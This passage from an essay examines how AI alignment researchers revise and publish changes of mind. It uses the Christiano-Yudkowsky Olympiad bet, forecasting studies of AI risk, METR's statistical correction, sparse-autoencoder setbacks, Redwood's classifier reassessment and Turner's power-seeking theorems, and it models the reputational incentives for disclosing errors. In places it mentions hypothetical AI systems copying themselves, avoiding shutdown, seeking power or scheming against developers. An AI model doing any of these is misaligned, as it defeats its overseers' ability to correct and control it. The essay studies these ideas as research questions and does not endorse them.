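| One failed replication, if a real effect would be half the planned size | 1.5 | 73% |
| AI does not win gold (against Yudkowsky's view) | 1.1 | 79% |

One good failed replication provides as much evidence as between three and four independent bets like this one, all won by the same person. Christiano wrote that such updates are "slow going" and that he would have preferred more bets.

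Even a ratio of 2 may be too high. Christiano originally suggested that if Yudkowsky won the bet, people who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter objected that neither had put much effort into the question, and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote. He explained that the bet was between two people who had each thought for a few hours, while readers wanted to know which of them had the better general picture of AI. He also called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

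Christiano learned more from the result about the timing of AI progress than about who was right. Before the outcome was known, he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden rise to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3.

The terms of the bet were also not entirely clear. They came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition for AI systems, and Yudkowsky objected to a rule that the system had to be open source. On the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano described confusion over whether the system had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of that year. Both men had used the looser wording early in their discussion. One commenter doubted that the July 2025 results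 met the bet's standards, but the market later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled for a bet on the Olympiad because they could not find a clean disagreement that involved something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and would resolve "before the end of days". They also discussed betting on whether the world economy would grow very fast before AI ended the world. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world ended, which would make winning unsatisfying.

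### How far people move

Strong evidence settles a question only if people respond to it. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) followed 1,096 psychologists through large replications. Participants first read summaries of published studies and estimated the probability that each effect was larger than trivial. Between 12 and 18 months later, they read the replication results and estimated it again. The study also calculated what each person's second estimate would have been, given their starting beliefs, if they had taken the replication at face value.

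| Direction of the replication evidence | Average belief before | Average belief after | Belief according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the effect | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| In favor of the effect | 68% | 80% | 97% |

When the evidence was against an effect, psychologists changed their beliefs substantially, but only about 60% as much as the model implied. Based on these averages, they treated evidence with a ratio of roughly 30 as if the ratio were about 4.

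Some of this caution may have been reasonable. The model assumes that the replication tested exactly the same effect, and psychologists who suspect that a changed procedure mattered should change their belief less. But McDiarmid found that even when participants gave the replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity, their average belief was still 17%, compared with the model's 4%.

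McDiarmid found little sign that psychologists were protecting favorite findings. Participants did not become clearly more critical of a replication's methods after seeing an unwelcome result, and those with a personal stake in a finding did not resist the evidence much more than others. They may have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and tried to look open-minded. Even so, the results suggest that when psychologists see the same strong evidence, most shift their beliefs in the same direction.

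The Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that could settle a dispute about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were skeptical of AI risk, including nine "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them.

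At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. After the skeptics had worked for a median of 80 hours and the concerned group for 31, the median estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk was getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

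Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Both sides also expected AI to outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the skeptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

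The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The question that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. They did not ask how much several answers together would change people's views, so the combined effect could be larger. Most of the questions run until 2030, and people may react differently from how they predicted in 2023.

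The next table shows the groups' median probabilities of catastrophe by 2100, depending on three possible events.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
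| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |

For the skeptics, the discovery of a dangerous model would have a likelihood ratio of about 9, close to that of a good failed replication. But their initial probability is so low that the discovery would raise it only to 1%. For the concerned group, the ratio would be about 1.1, because they already half expect such models. These ratios are rough, since they come from group medians rather than one person's forecasts. Still, they suggest why an observation can be strong evidence for some people but do little to resolve the dispute.

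People who agree on what happened may also disagree about what it means. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if a model resisted being shut down, someone already worried about AI might picture it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might expect a harmless incident that barely met the wording of the question.

A precise probability may also imply more knowledge than anyone has. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has some hidden sides. One side is known to have a star, and three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star could then be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, and a single number would hide that range. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind rather than randomness. If so, a forecaster who moves from 25% to 20% may have learned something, or may just have picked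 a different point in a range they could never narrow.

### Psychology's theories were hard to test too

The comparison so far is too favorable to psychology, because it sets the field's findings beside some of the least testable claims about AI. Psychology also has theories, and the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that researchers rarely tested them in ways that seriously risked showing them wrong. If a theory predicts only that one group will score higher than another, the prediction has about an even chance of coming true even when the theory is false, because some difference nearly always turns up with enough participants. A correct prediction then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.5 = 2, the same as the Olympiad bet.

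A failed replication may also leave the theory behind a finding intact, since its supporters can blame the particular task. Researchers comparing rival theories of consciousness have had similar difficulties. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports part of an adversarial collaboration called INTREPID, explains that an experiment may test one theory directly while supporters of the others need extra assumptions to make any prediction. They then have little confidence in that prediction, and its failure counts little against their theory. Looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can also lead researchers to a side issue, much as Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up with school mathematics.

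Scientists in adversarial collaborations do not often persuade each other to switch sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of surveyed participants described some change of belief, 24% none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did, which is progress even though none of them gave up a theory.

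So the fields differ in degree, but the difference is still large. A psychologist who doubts a finding can usually run another study, and several weak studies can add up to strong evidence. An alignment researcher who doubts an argument about systems more capable than people has no such system to study. If the predicted outcome is a catastrophe, the decisive observation might also come too late to be useful.

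The 13 loss-of-confidence statements all concerned empirical findings, which are among the more testable claims in psychology. Their closest counterparts in alignment are measured results and claims about methods. A researcher who finds a scoring bug in a published test is in much the same position as Strand.

### Telling learning from drift

When no test can settle a claim, researchers have to use judgment in deciding whether to change their minds about it. Even a sincere researcher may not know whether they changed their mind because they found a weak premise or because their colleagues disagreed with them. Readers can judge the change only by the reasons given, and someone who has gradually adopted their colleagues' view can usually find good reasons for it.

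This matters because alignment researchers' opinions are themselves evidence for other people. The concerned group expected to react far more if respected alignment researchers changed their minds than if a dangerous model were discovered (see the table of cruxes). Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, but they allow that people may simply defer to their peers.

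Deference can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose five researchers announce that they have given up a view, and a reader who is 80% confident in it treats each announcement as evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of 2. The announcements might read the same whether or not the researchers reached their conclusions independently. If they did, the combined ratio is 32 and the reader's confidence should fall to 11%. If four of them just followed the first, it should fall only to 67%.

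A researcher's past estimates offer a partial check on how well they weigh evidence, because someone who weighs it well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 35% chance that a dangerous ability will appear by 2030. Her estimate will rise to 28% if the ability appears and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. The average, weighted by probability, is the 20% she started with. A researcher whose estimates move the same way year after year may therefore be following a trend among colleagues.

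But slow learning looks the same from outside. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study revised their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, so more evidence of the same kind should move them further that way. A reader who sees only one revision cannot use this check. Christiano made his revision easier to judge by publishing, years before the gold medals, how much they would change his view.

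## Changes of mind that alignment researchers have published

Christiano said in advance how much an Olympiad gold medal would change his view. Other alignment researchers have explained their changes of mind afterwards, in blog posts, corrections and notes added to old work. Five examples are a statistical mistake, two results that turned out weaker than they first looked, a line of research that a team scaled back, and a mathematical argument that its author came to think was irrelevant. Only some of these resemble psychology's loss-of-confidence statements, because one involved no mistake and in another the mistake did not change the main conclusion.

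### A mistake in a well-known measurement

METR publishes an estimate of AI progress called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. On March 3, 2026, METR fixed a mistake in the statistics behind this estimate, and the figures for recent models fell by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake.

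METR gives each model about 230 tasks, which would take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours, and usually lets it try each task eight times. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software should have chosen the *h* and β that best fit the results, but it also penalized large values of β (a technique called regularization), which made every curve slightly too flat.

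A small change in slope can considerably change the estimated horizon of a strong model. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, the formula gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours when β is 1 and about 4.7 hours when β is 0.9. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the estimate instead, so it also made progress from older to newer models look somewhat faster than it was.

METR openly called this a mistake, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists "a modelling error correction" among its work. The researcher who wrote the correction thought there might be other mistakes and checked the rest of the analysis. The researcher found no second error of the same kind among the main choices, but several reasonable alternatives to those choices changed the figures more than the mistake had.

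| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | Down by up to 20% |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Drop the tasks that are publicly available | Down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6; generally within 5–10% for other models |
| Allow for errors in the estimated task lengths | Down by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
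| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

After the last and largest of these corrections, METR's figures were still well within the margins of error it had already published, so a reader who had taken those margins seriously had little reason to change their view of AI progress.

Six weeks before the fix, METR (2026) had published notes by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors. The author still believed the core results but thought many people overstated their precision or misunderstood them, for instance by taking the time horizon to mean how long an AI can work alone. The notes clarified the paper without withdrawing anything in it.

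Outsiders can check much of this work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the analysis code and data, and keeps the original series from March 2025 alongside the current one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is one outside analysis. In the comments, a statistician who does some work for METR agreed with the critic's way of calculating 80% time horizons. It is unclear whether such criticism led METR to find the mistake it fixed in March.

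### Results that looked better than they were

In two other cases, the researchers' calculations were sound, but they drew too favorable a conclusion from them. The first case involves sparse autoencoders, which are used to study the insides of language models. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds these activations from a few components, called latents, chosen from many thousands. Researchers hoped each latent would match one recognizable concept, so they could see which concepts a model was using.

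Sparse probing tests sparse autoencoders by checking whether a few of their latents are enough to classify text. One team posted its first findings from this method and published a full paper a few months later. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team described its results as "now substantially more negative". Sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods, even in the difficult conditions where the team had expected them to help.

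The team also wrote that promising results had "initially tricked" them several times, and that each time the advantage disappeared once they worked hard to find a strong competing method. They admitted in the same post that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win. A machine-learning researcher whose favored method comes out ahead may be tempted to stop looking for better competitors, which is much like the temptation behind p-hacking.

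Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, overstated the results of a more ambitious project. Its team wanted to show that an AI system could avoid a certain kind of failure almost without exception, and they used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for a catastrophe. One model added a sentence to a short story, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any sentence in which someone got hurt. Hired workers looked for sentences with injuries that the classifier would miss, and the team then trained the classifier on those examples, a method called adversarial training.

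Redwood's first blog post on the results described the classifier as significantly harder to fool after adversarial training, and presented the work as progress toward techniques that might make deceptive AI much less likely. The figures in the post were more modest. Workers with special software needed 26 minutes to find a failure after the training, up from 13 minutes before. On ordinary stories, an estimated 0.002% of the accepted sentences contained an injury, compared with 0.003% before, and the error bars were large.

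Oliver Habryka asked in a comment whether the project had worked, since he had hoped it would make attacks many orders of magnitude harder, and it had made them only twice as hard. Another commenter questioned the claim that the software made failures about 1,000 times easier to find. That figure compared workers using the software with random sampling, but workers without the software would not search at random. When the team compared workers with and without the software, it found that the software roughly doubled their speed at finding the mild failures they usually produced.

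In the team's reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published on September 17, 2022, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote that they had fallen well short of their target. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the classifier passed more than 99% of one set of the workers' software-assisted examples, although people had found injuries in 79% of a similar set. A team member also took only about 40 minutes to write a gruesome sentence that the classifier rated as 0.10% likely to contain an injury. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement was an illusion, because the classifier may only have learned to recognize the style of the workers' examples.

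"We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished," Ziegler wrote. The team put a note on the original post that called its tone overly positive and linked to the reassessment. They did not claim to have shown that adversarial training cannot work, because their own poor choices in training could explain the failure. Ziegler thanked Habryka, among others, for detailed feedback, which suggests that outside criticism played some part.

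Readers received the reassessment warmly, giving it 143 points in votes. One called it great and said it gave them hope that people in the field could say "oops", learn and move on. The team announced no change of strategy, since it still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches and planned to continue with simpler tasks. Critics of Redwood later wrote that, as they understood it, the organization had largely canceled the project.

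### A change of strategy without an error

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and had released a large set of them for other researchers. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving basic research on them lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that nobody knows the "true" concepts inside a language model, so it is hard to tell directly whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. They decided to test whether the tool was useful for something else. They reasoned that if it was ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting a deceptive model, it should already make something new possible.

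They chose the task of recognizing harmful user requests. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the test prompts included tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards that did not appear in the training data. The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples and works directly on the activations.

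The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost useful information.

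Smith and colleagues called these results disheartening but said they would not have changed course on that basis alone. Other teams had reported similar disappointments with different tasks, and clear successes were rare. No single negative result was strong evidence, but a real breakthrough should by then have beaten simple methods more often.

The team still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful in some situations. It had used them to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in its training data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. It speculated that the field had invested too much in the tool, listed other topics it would explore, and described what might lead it to return to sparse autoencoders. Later evidence has mostly supported the team's decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four leading designs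 on artificial data in which the true features were known. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

Readers praised the team's candor, but not all of them accepted its reasoning. LessWrong's editors featured the post, and one commended it for explaining a deeper shift and seeming well calibrated about how large that shift should be. A commenter objected that the test favored linear probes because it started from a human definition of harmful intent. In the commenter's view, a model may use a slightly different concept, and the autoencoder may have found that one. Smith and colleagues had acknowledged a version of this possibility but argued that the result would still count against using the tool in practice.

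Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, reacted partly by quoting his own messages from 2024 to show that he had long regarded sparse autoencoders as a sophisticated way of sorting data into clusters. He thought that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's workings probably did need to revise their views substantially. He also conceded that a simple competing method had weakened his confidence in a technique of his own. How much researchers needed to change their minds in response to the evidence therefore depended on what they had expected.

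### A theorem whose author doubts its relevance

Alex Turner spent much of his PhD on a mathematical version of an old worry in alignment, that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied simple worlds in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They proved that in many such worlds, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, keeping options open is optimal for most possible reward functions.

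*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's forum post about the paper, illustrates the idea with an example. An agent can take candy now, which ends the game, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Each outcome gets a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent cares enough about the long run, waiting is best for two thirds of the possible reward functions, because two of the three final outcomes require it. Turner defines an agent's power as its average reward across all these goals if it chooses optimally. The best of *n* random rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so an agent that has waited and can choose between two outcomes can expect 2/3, while one that took the candy can expect 1/2.

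On May 16, 2023, almost three and a half years after the paper first appeared, Turner added a note at the top of the post. He now considered it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He warned that it would probably harm readers' intuitions about alignment unless they had first absorbed a later essay of his, which he linked.

In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding some of its behavior. Turner had once written as though the trained system would pursue reward as its goal. He came to think that reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the system, so training on a reward need not produce a system that seeks it. If he is right, a theorem about the best behavior for most reward functions is little help in predicting how trained systems will behave.

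Another researcher, posting as ricraz, had made a related criticism years before. Ricraz argued that thinking about perfectly optimal behavior was misguided, because optimal behavior in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and have little in common with what real systems do. Turner replied that a physicist can learn something by starting with a spherical cow. He later added to the exchange that ricraz had been "very right", and that not listening had been "a serious error" that made his work much less useful.

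Turner was more willing to blame others in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024). He wrote that he had "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems", but he attributed this to a mistaken idea about reward that he traced to earlier writing, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Most of the essay criticizes other people's arguments. Across the essay and his reply to ricraz, Turner accepts responsibility for keeping a bad assumption but not for inventing it.

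He has not disowned all the work. He says a sequel published in 2022 dropped the assumption of optimal behavior and has some chance of applying to realistic systems, but he was reluctant to publicize it because he thought it might add to the confusion. He also added disclaimers to the original paper, but the preprint server still offers earlier versions, so a reader who follows an old link may reach one without them. One of those earlier versions already cautioned that trained systems rarely behave optimally and that the theorems did not prove superintelligent AI would seek power.

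The 2024 essay also left much of the wider disagreement unresolved. Turner argued that developers would not produce a scheming AI just by training larger models on text and then lightly adjusting them with human feedback. A reader asked about a different method, which he or she said many worried researchers expected to produce powerful AI: training a system for a very long time to achieve results in varied environments. Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea", though he did not think it would lead to disaster by default.

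### Which cases would meet psychology's rules

By the rules of the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which covered only empirical findings, two of the five cases would probably qualify.

| Case | Central claim | Own error | Own responsibility | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Kept | Yes | Yes | No, it is a correction |
| Sparse probing | Largely given up | Yes, weak comparisons | Yes | Probably |
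| Redwood's injury classifier | Largely given up | Yes, overstated results | Yes | Probably |
| Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | No single claim | No | Does not apply | No, it is new evidence and a new strategy |
| Turner's theorems | Proofs kept, relevance given up | Yes | Partly | No, it is not an empirical finding |

Redwood's reassessment is the closest match. It belongs with the statements that Rohrer and colleagues classed as invalid inference, because the conclusion failed even though the published numbers held up. The sparse-probing case is less clear, because the earlier post reported preliminary findings from an ongoing project and the team replaced them within months. Like Zentall's statement about his pigeons, the revision is close to normal scientific progress.

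Turner's case doesn't fit the project's rules well, but he may have had more to regret than anyone else on the list, because he spent years on work that he now thinks missed the point. Even a valid proof or a replicable experiment can fail to help answer the question that motivated it. Psychologists can make this kind of error too, by studying a real effect that has no bearing on the theory they care about, but the project's rules did not call for reporting it.

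### Whether measurements are easier to correct than arguments

Researchers may correct a faulty measurement more readily than they withdraw an argument, and the delays in these cases are consistent with that. The sparse-probing team revised its findings within months. METR's mistake seems to date from the first version of its time-horizon model, in March 2025, so it lasted about a year. Turner took more than three years to attach his warning.

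This is weak evidence, because only one of the five cases is about an argument. Turner's delay may also have had more to do with him, or with how quickly AI was changing, than with arguments in general. The list includes only mistakes that someone eventually admitted. If many measurement errors are never corrected, researchers could be no better at fixing them than at withdrawing arguments, and we couldn't tell from the few corrections we see.

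Even when a claim rests on data, what researchers have trouble giving up may be their interpretation of it. Redwood's team reported from the beginning that attacks took 26 minutes instead of 13. Nobody had to correct that number, but the team changed its account of what it meant. Google DeepMind's team also trusted its measurements, and had to decide how much those results counted against years of further work on the same tool.

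With arguments, unlike measurements, it is often hard to establish what the original claim was, and this difference may matter more than researchers' willingness to change their minds. In a 2024 essay, Turner criticized the "counting argument" that training will probably produce a scheming AI because far more possible goals are compatible with scheming than with cooperation. Drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, he replied that similar reasoning would imply that neural networks memorize their training data and fail on anything new, but in practice they often generalize well.

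According to Turner, Evan Hubinger, a defender of the argument, agreed that counting possible functions in this way is invalid. But Hubinger said he had always been counting something else, such as the possible settings of a network's internal parameters, or relying on a formal measure of simplicity. Turner did not believe the argument could have worked that way, so they disagreed about whether it had failed or only needed clarifying. METR could not have had this dispute about its penalty term, because anyone could check whether the formula included it.

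Researchers may therefore revise arguments quite often without anyone recording a withdrawal. An author can restate an argument in a stronger form, stop using it, or mention a change of view in a comment that few people read. In one forum thread, a participant explained in some detail why they no longer thought AI systems were likely to deceive their developers during training, but they had no earlier paper to correct. The five cases suggest that measurement errors are easier to identify and describe precisely than errors in arguments, but they do not show that alignment researchers are more willing to admit them.

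### Changes that nobody published

No one appears to have surveyed alignment researchers on whether they have lost confidence in their own published work or kept a change of mind to themselves. Without even a rough counterpart to the psychologists' survey, it is impossible to say whether these five cases are a large or a tiny share of the total.

These five changes of mind are certainly not a representative sample. Four of them appeared on LessWrong or its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, where readers tend to reward this kind of candor. All five scaled back an earlier claim or hope. Researchers who find they were too cautious may just publish a bolder paper without calling the old one a mistake. Turner was also writing about his own academic work, and the other researchers work for organizations that allowed them to discuss disappointing results.

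When people change their minds silently, others have to guess why. In one forum discussion, a participant wondered whether several safety researchers had left OpenAI because they had lost faith in a research strategy. Another had heard that they were unhappy with the work the company was assigning them. Neither claimed to know. If the researchers had lost faith in the strategy, their departures were useful evidence about it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether that was the reason or whether it was an ordinary dispute at work.

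A list of published revisions also leaves out people who should have changed their minds and did not. They are even harder to count, because someone has to decide which views the evidence had already undermined. For example, two participants in the same discussion disagreed about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organizations. One thought MIRI deserved a passing grade because it had for some time given less priority to the theoretical research it once favored. The other gave it some credit for changing course but thought it had taken far too long.

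## What an alignment researcher gains or loses by publishing a change of mind

An alignment researcher who has quietly changed their mind has to guess how readers would react to an announcement. Readers would learn that the researcher had been wrong, which happens more often to careless people, and was willing to say so, which may be more common among careful people. The researcher's reputation rises if the honesty impresses readers more than the mistake worries them.

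### What readers can infer from an admission

Suppose that some researchers are careful and the rest are careless. A careful researcher makes an error in a given paper with probability *e*₁ and discloses an error with probability *d*₁. For a careless researcher, the probabilities are *e*₂ and *d*₂. Careful researchers then publish admissions at a rate of *e*₁ × *d*₁, and careless ones at a rate of *e*₂ × *d*₂. An admission should improve readers' opinion of its author if the first rate is higher, which means that

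*d*₁ / *d*₂ > *e*₂ / *e*₁.

If careless researchers make twice as many errors as careful ones, disclosing an error is evidence of care only if careful researchers are more than twice as likely to disclose each error they make. This could be true even if both groups are equally honest, because careless researchers may notice fewer of their own errors.

In an invented example, 30 of 100 careful researchers and 60 of 100 careless ones have an error in a paper. If 60% of those careful researchers and 10% of those careless ones disclose the error, 18 careful and 6 careless researchers admit to one. Readers who thought an author 50% likely to be careful should then raise that estimate to 75% (18/24) after an admission. If the careful researchers also disclose at a rate of 10%, only 3 of them admit to an error, alongside the same 6 careless researchers, and an admission should lower the estimate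 to 33%.

How much readers can infer from an author's silence depends on whether they can see that the author made an error. If they can't, the silent authors include everyone who made no error, so readers learn very little from silence. If another team has exposed the error, readers need to consider only the 90 researchers who made errors. A third of them are careful, so the exposure alone has lowered the probability that the author is careful to 33%, and silence may lower it further.

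| Disclosure rates (careful, careless) | Chance of being careful after an admission | After silence, if the error is hidden | After silence, if the error is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1 | 75% | 47% | 18% |
| 0.3, 0.2 | 43% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 33% | 51% | 33% |

In the middle row, admitting an error helps the author if the error is already public and hurts if it is hidden. Admitting it leaves the author at 43%, compared with 30% for staying silent about a public error and 51% for staying silent about a hidden one. Readers have already counted a public error against the author, so admitting it helps as long as careful people are even slightly more likely to do so. Admitting a hidden error also reveals it, so it helps only if careful people are so much more likely to admit errors that the admission outweighs the error.

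This fits the rating experiments, in which scientists gained most from conceding a failure that everyone already knew about, but it is less encouraging for alignment. Anyone with METR's code and data could have found the mistake in its time horizons, but a researcher who notices a flaw in their own argument about future AI systems may be the only person who ever does. Researchers are therefore likely to gain the least reputation from disclosing errors that others most need them to point out.

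Nobody has measured these disclosure rates in alignment research, so readers have to guess them. Rohrer and colleagues urge readers to be charitable, arguing that errors are so common that a researcher's willingness to admit them doesn't reliably indicate that they make more. Because admitting an error is risky, or at least seems so, readers could also take an admission as a credible sign that the author cares about getting the record right.

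This argument is in some tension with their hope that self-correction will become routine. Admitting an error is a sign of character only while some people avoid doing it. If all 200 researchers disclosed every error, readers would learn only about the error from an admission, and the chance that its author is careful would drop to 33%. The chance for an author who admitted nothing would rise to 64%, because 70 careful and 40 careless researchers would have no errors to admit. Other researchers would be much better informed, but authors would again have a reason to hide their errors. The same can happen to an individual researcher, because once readers are sure that a colleague discloses everything, they learn from each new admission only that there was another mistake.

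A change of mind that involves no error, such as a forecast revised on new evidence, is easier to publish than an admission of error, as long as readers understand that the researcher made no mistake. Careful forecasters may even find more reasons to revise than careless ones if they look harder for evidence against their own views.

### Why newcomers exaggerate and veterans dig in

Economists have studied how people report what they know when their reports affect their reputations. Prendergast and Stole (*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, 1996) modeled a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates what he has learned. Eventually he becomes too reluctant to change his investments in response to new information.

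*Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (Li, 2007) explains why the manager's behavior reverses. More capable managers receive more precise information, and outsiders judge its precision from how much a manager's investments change. A new manager has no reputation tied to the conventional view, so a big departure from it suggests he has precise information. Later, a big change suggests his own earlier choices were wrong.

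Forecasts of powerful AI could follow the same pattern. Suppose most people expect it in 2045 and a newcomer finds some evidence for 2035. The stronger her evidence, the closer her forecast should move to 2035. But if she wants to seem well informed, she will announce a date near 2035 even if her evidence is weak. After defending that date for ten years, she might privately come to think 2055 more likely. Admitting this would reveal how weak her first evidence was, so she says 2040. If researchers behave like this, readers should discount a newcomer's dramatic change of mind and suspect that a veteran who publicly changes her forecast a little has privately changed it more. Prendergast and Stole had investment managers in mind, however, and it is a guess that alignment researchers behave this way.

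In their model, admitting a bad decision always hurts the manager. Li shows that it can help if people's information improves at different speeds. In Li's model, a consultant gives a client an early report and a final one, and the truth comes out afterwards. A smart consultant has better information than a mediocre one, and that information may also improve faster.

In an invented example, a smart consultant's first impression is right 60% of the time and the second 90%, while a mediocre consultant's are right 50% and 60% of the time. The two impressions conflict in 42% of cases for the smart consultant and 50% for the mediocre one. If everyone reported honestly, a change of mind would therefore be a slight sign of mediocrity. But the mediocre consultant has little confidence in the second impression and may repeat the first report in the hope of being right twice and looking brilliant. If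 mediocre consultants hide half of their conflicts this way, they change their reports in only 25% of cases. With equal numbers of each type, someone who changes a report is then 63% likely to be smart.

Consistency remains appealing to consultants when the client's decision is not very sensitive to accuracy. When a wrong decision would be disastrous, the client pays far more for a consultant who seems excellent, which makes the gamble more attractive to mediocre consultants and a change of mind more impressive. If mediocre consultants improve faster than smart ones, both types repeat their first reports, so the client learns nothing from the second.

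Li assumes that the client eventually learns the truth, so a consultant who refuses to change their mind risks being wrong twice in public. This risk is much lower for an alignment researcher who defends an argument about systems that may not exist for decades. Refusing to change one's mind then has little downside, so one would expect more people to do it.

Researchers may also be slow to abandon a strategy. Halac and Kremer (2016) studied managers who privately learn how a project is going and may delay quitting because admitting failure would hurt their reputations. A team that has spent four years on a research program, and won funding on its promise, could have a similar reason to ask for a fifth year.

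In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) present experimental evidence that people reward consistency. In their experiment, 64 participants estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the correct number was the same for both. Another 32 participants each chose one of two estimators for a further task and earned more if that estimator did well. They saw only how far apart each estimator's two estimates were, and 75% of them chose the more consistent one.

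The estimators had anticipated this. Their two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a separate group that nobody would choose from. In the separate group, people with closer estimates were also more accurate, so consistency was a sign of skill. Among the estimators who hoped to be chosen, this relationship disappeared, because anyone could look consistent by writing nearly the same number twice. Falk and Zimmermann's later paper, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), again reports that consistency goes with skill and that other people value it.

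Another of the 2011 experiments is more like a change of mind than the letter-counting one, in which participants learned nothing between their two estimates. Participants estimated the number of peas in a bowl of 3,000 and then learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615. Those who had already written down an estimate for the experimenter used this information less than those who had only looked at the bowl, and they earned less as a result. Only 54 people took part, and the stakes were a few euros. Still, if showing a number to one experimenter makes people neglect useful evidence, publishing arguments for several years might do the same.

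### Pressures particular to alignment

The best-documented pressure on alignment researchers is that a large share of the field's philanthropic money comes from a few sources. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures on the field's funders, though many of the figures are best guesses from public information. The next table shows four of these funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
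|---|---|---|
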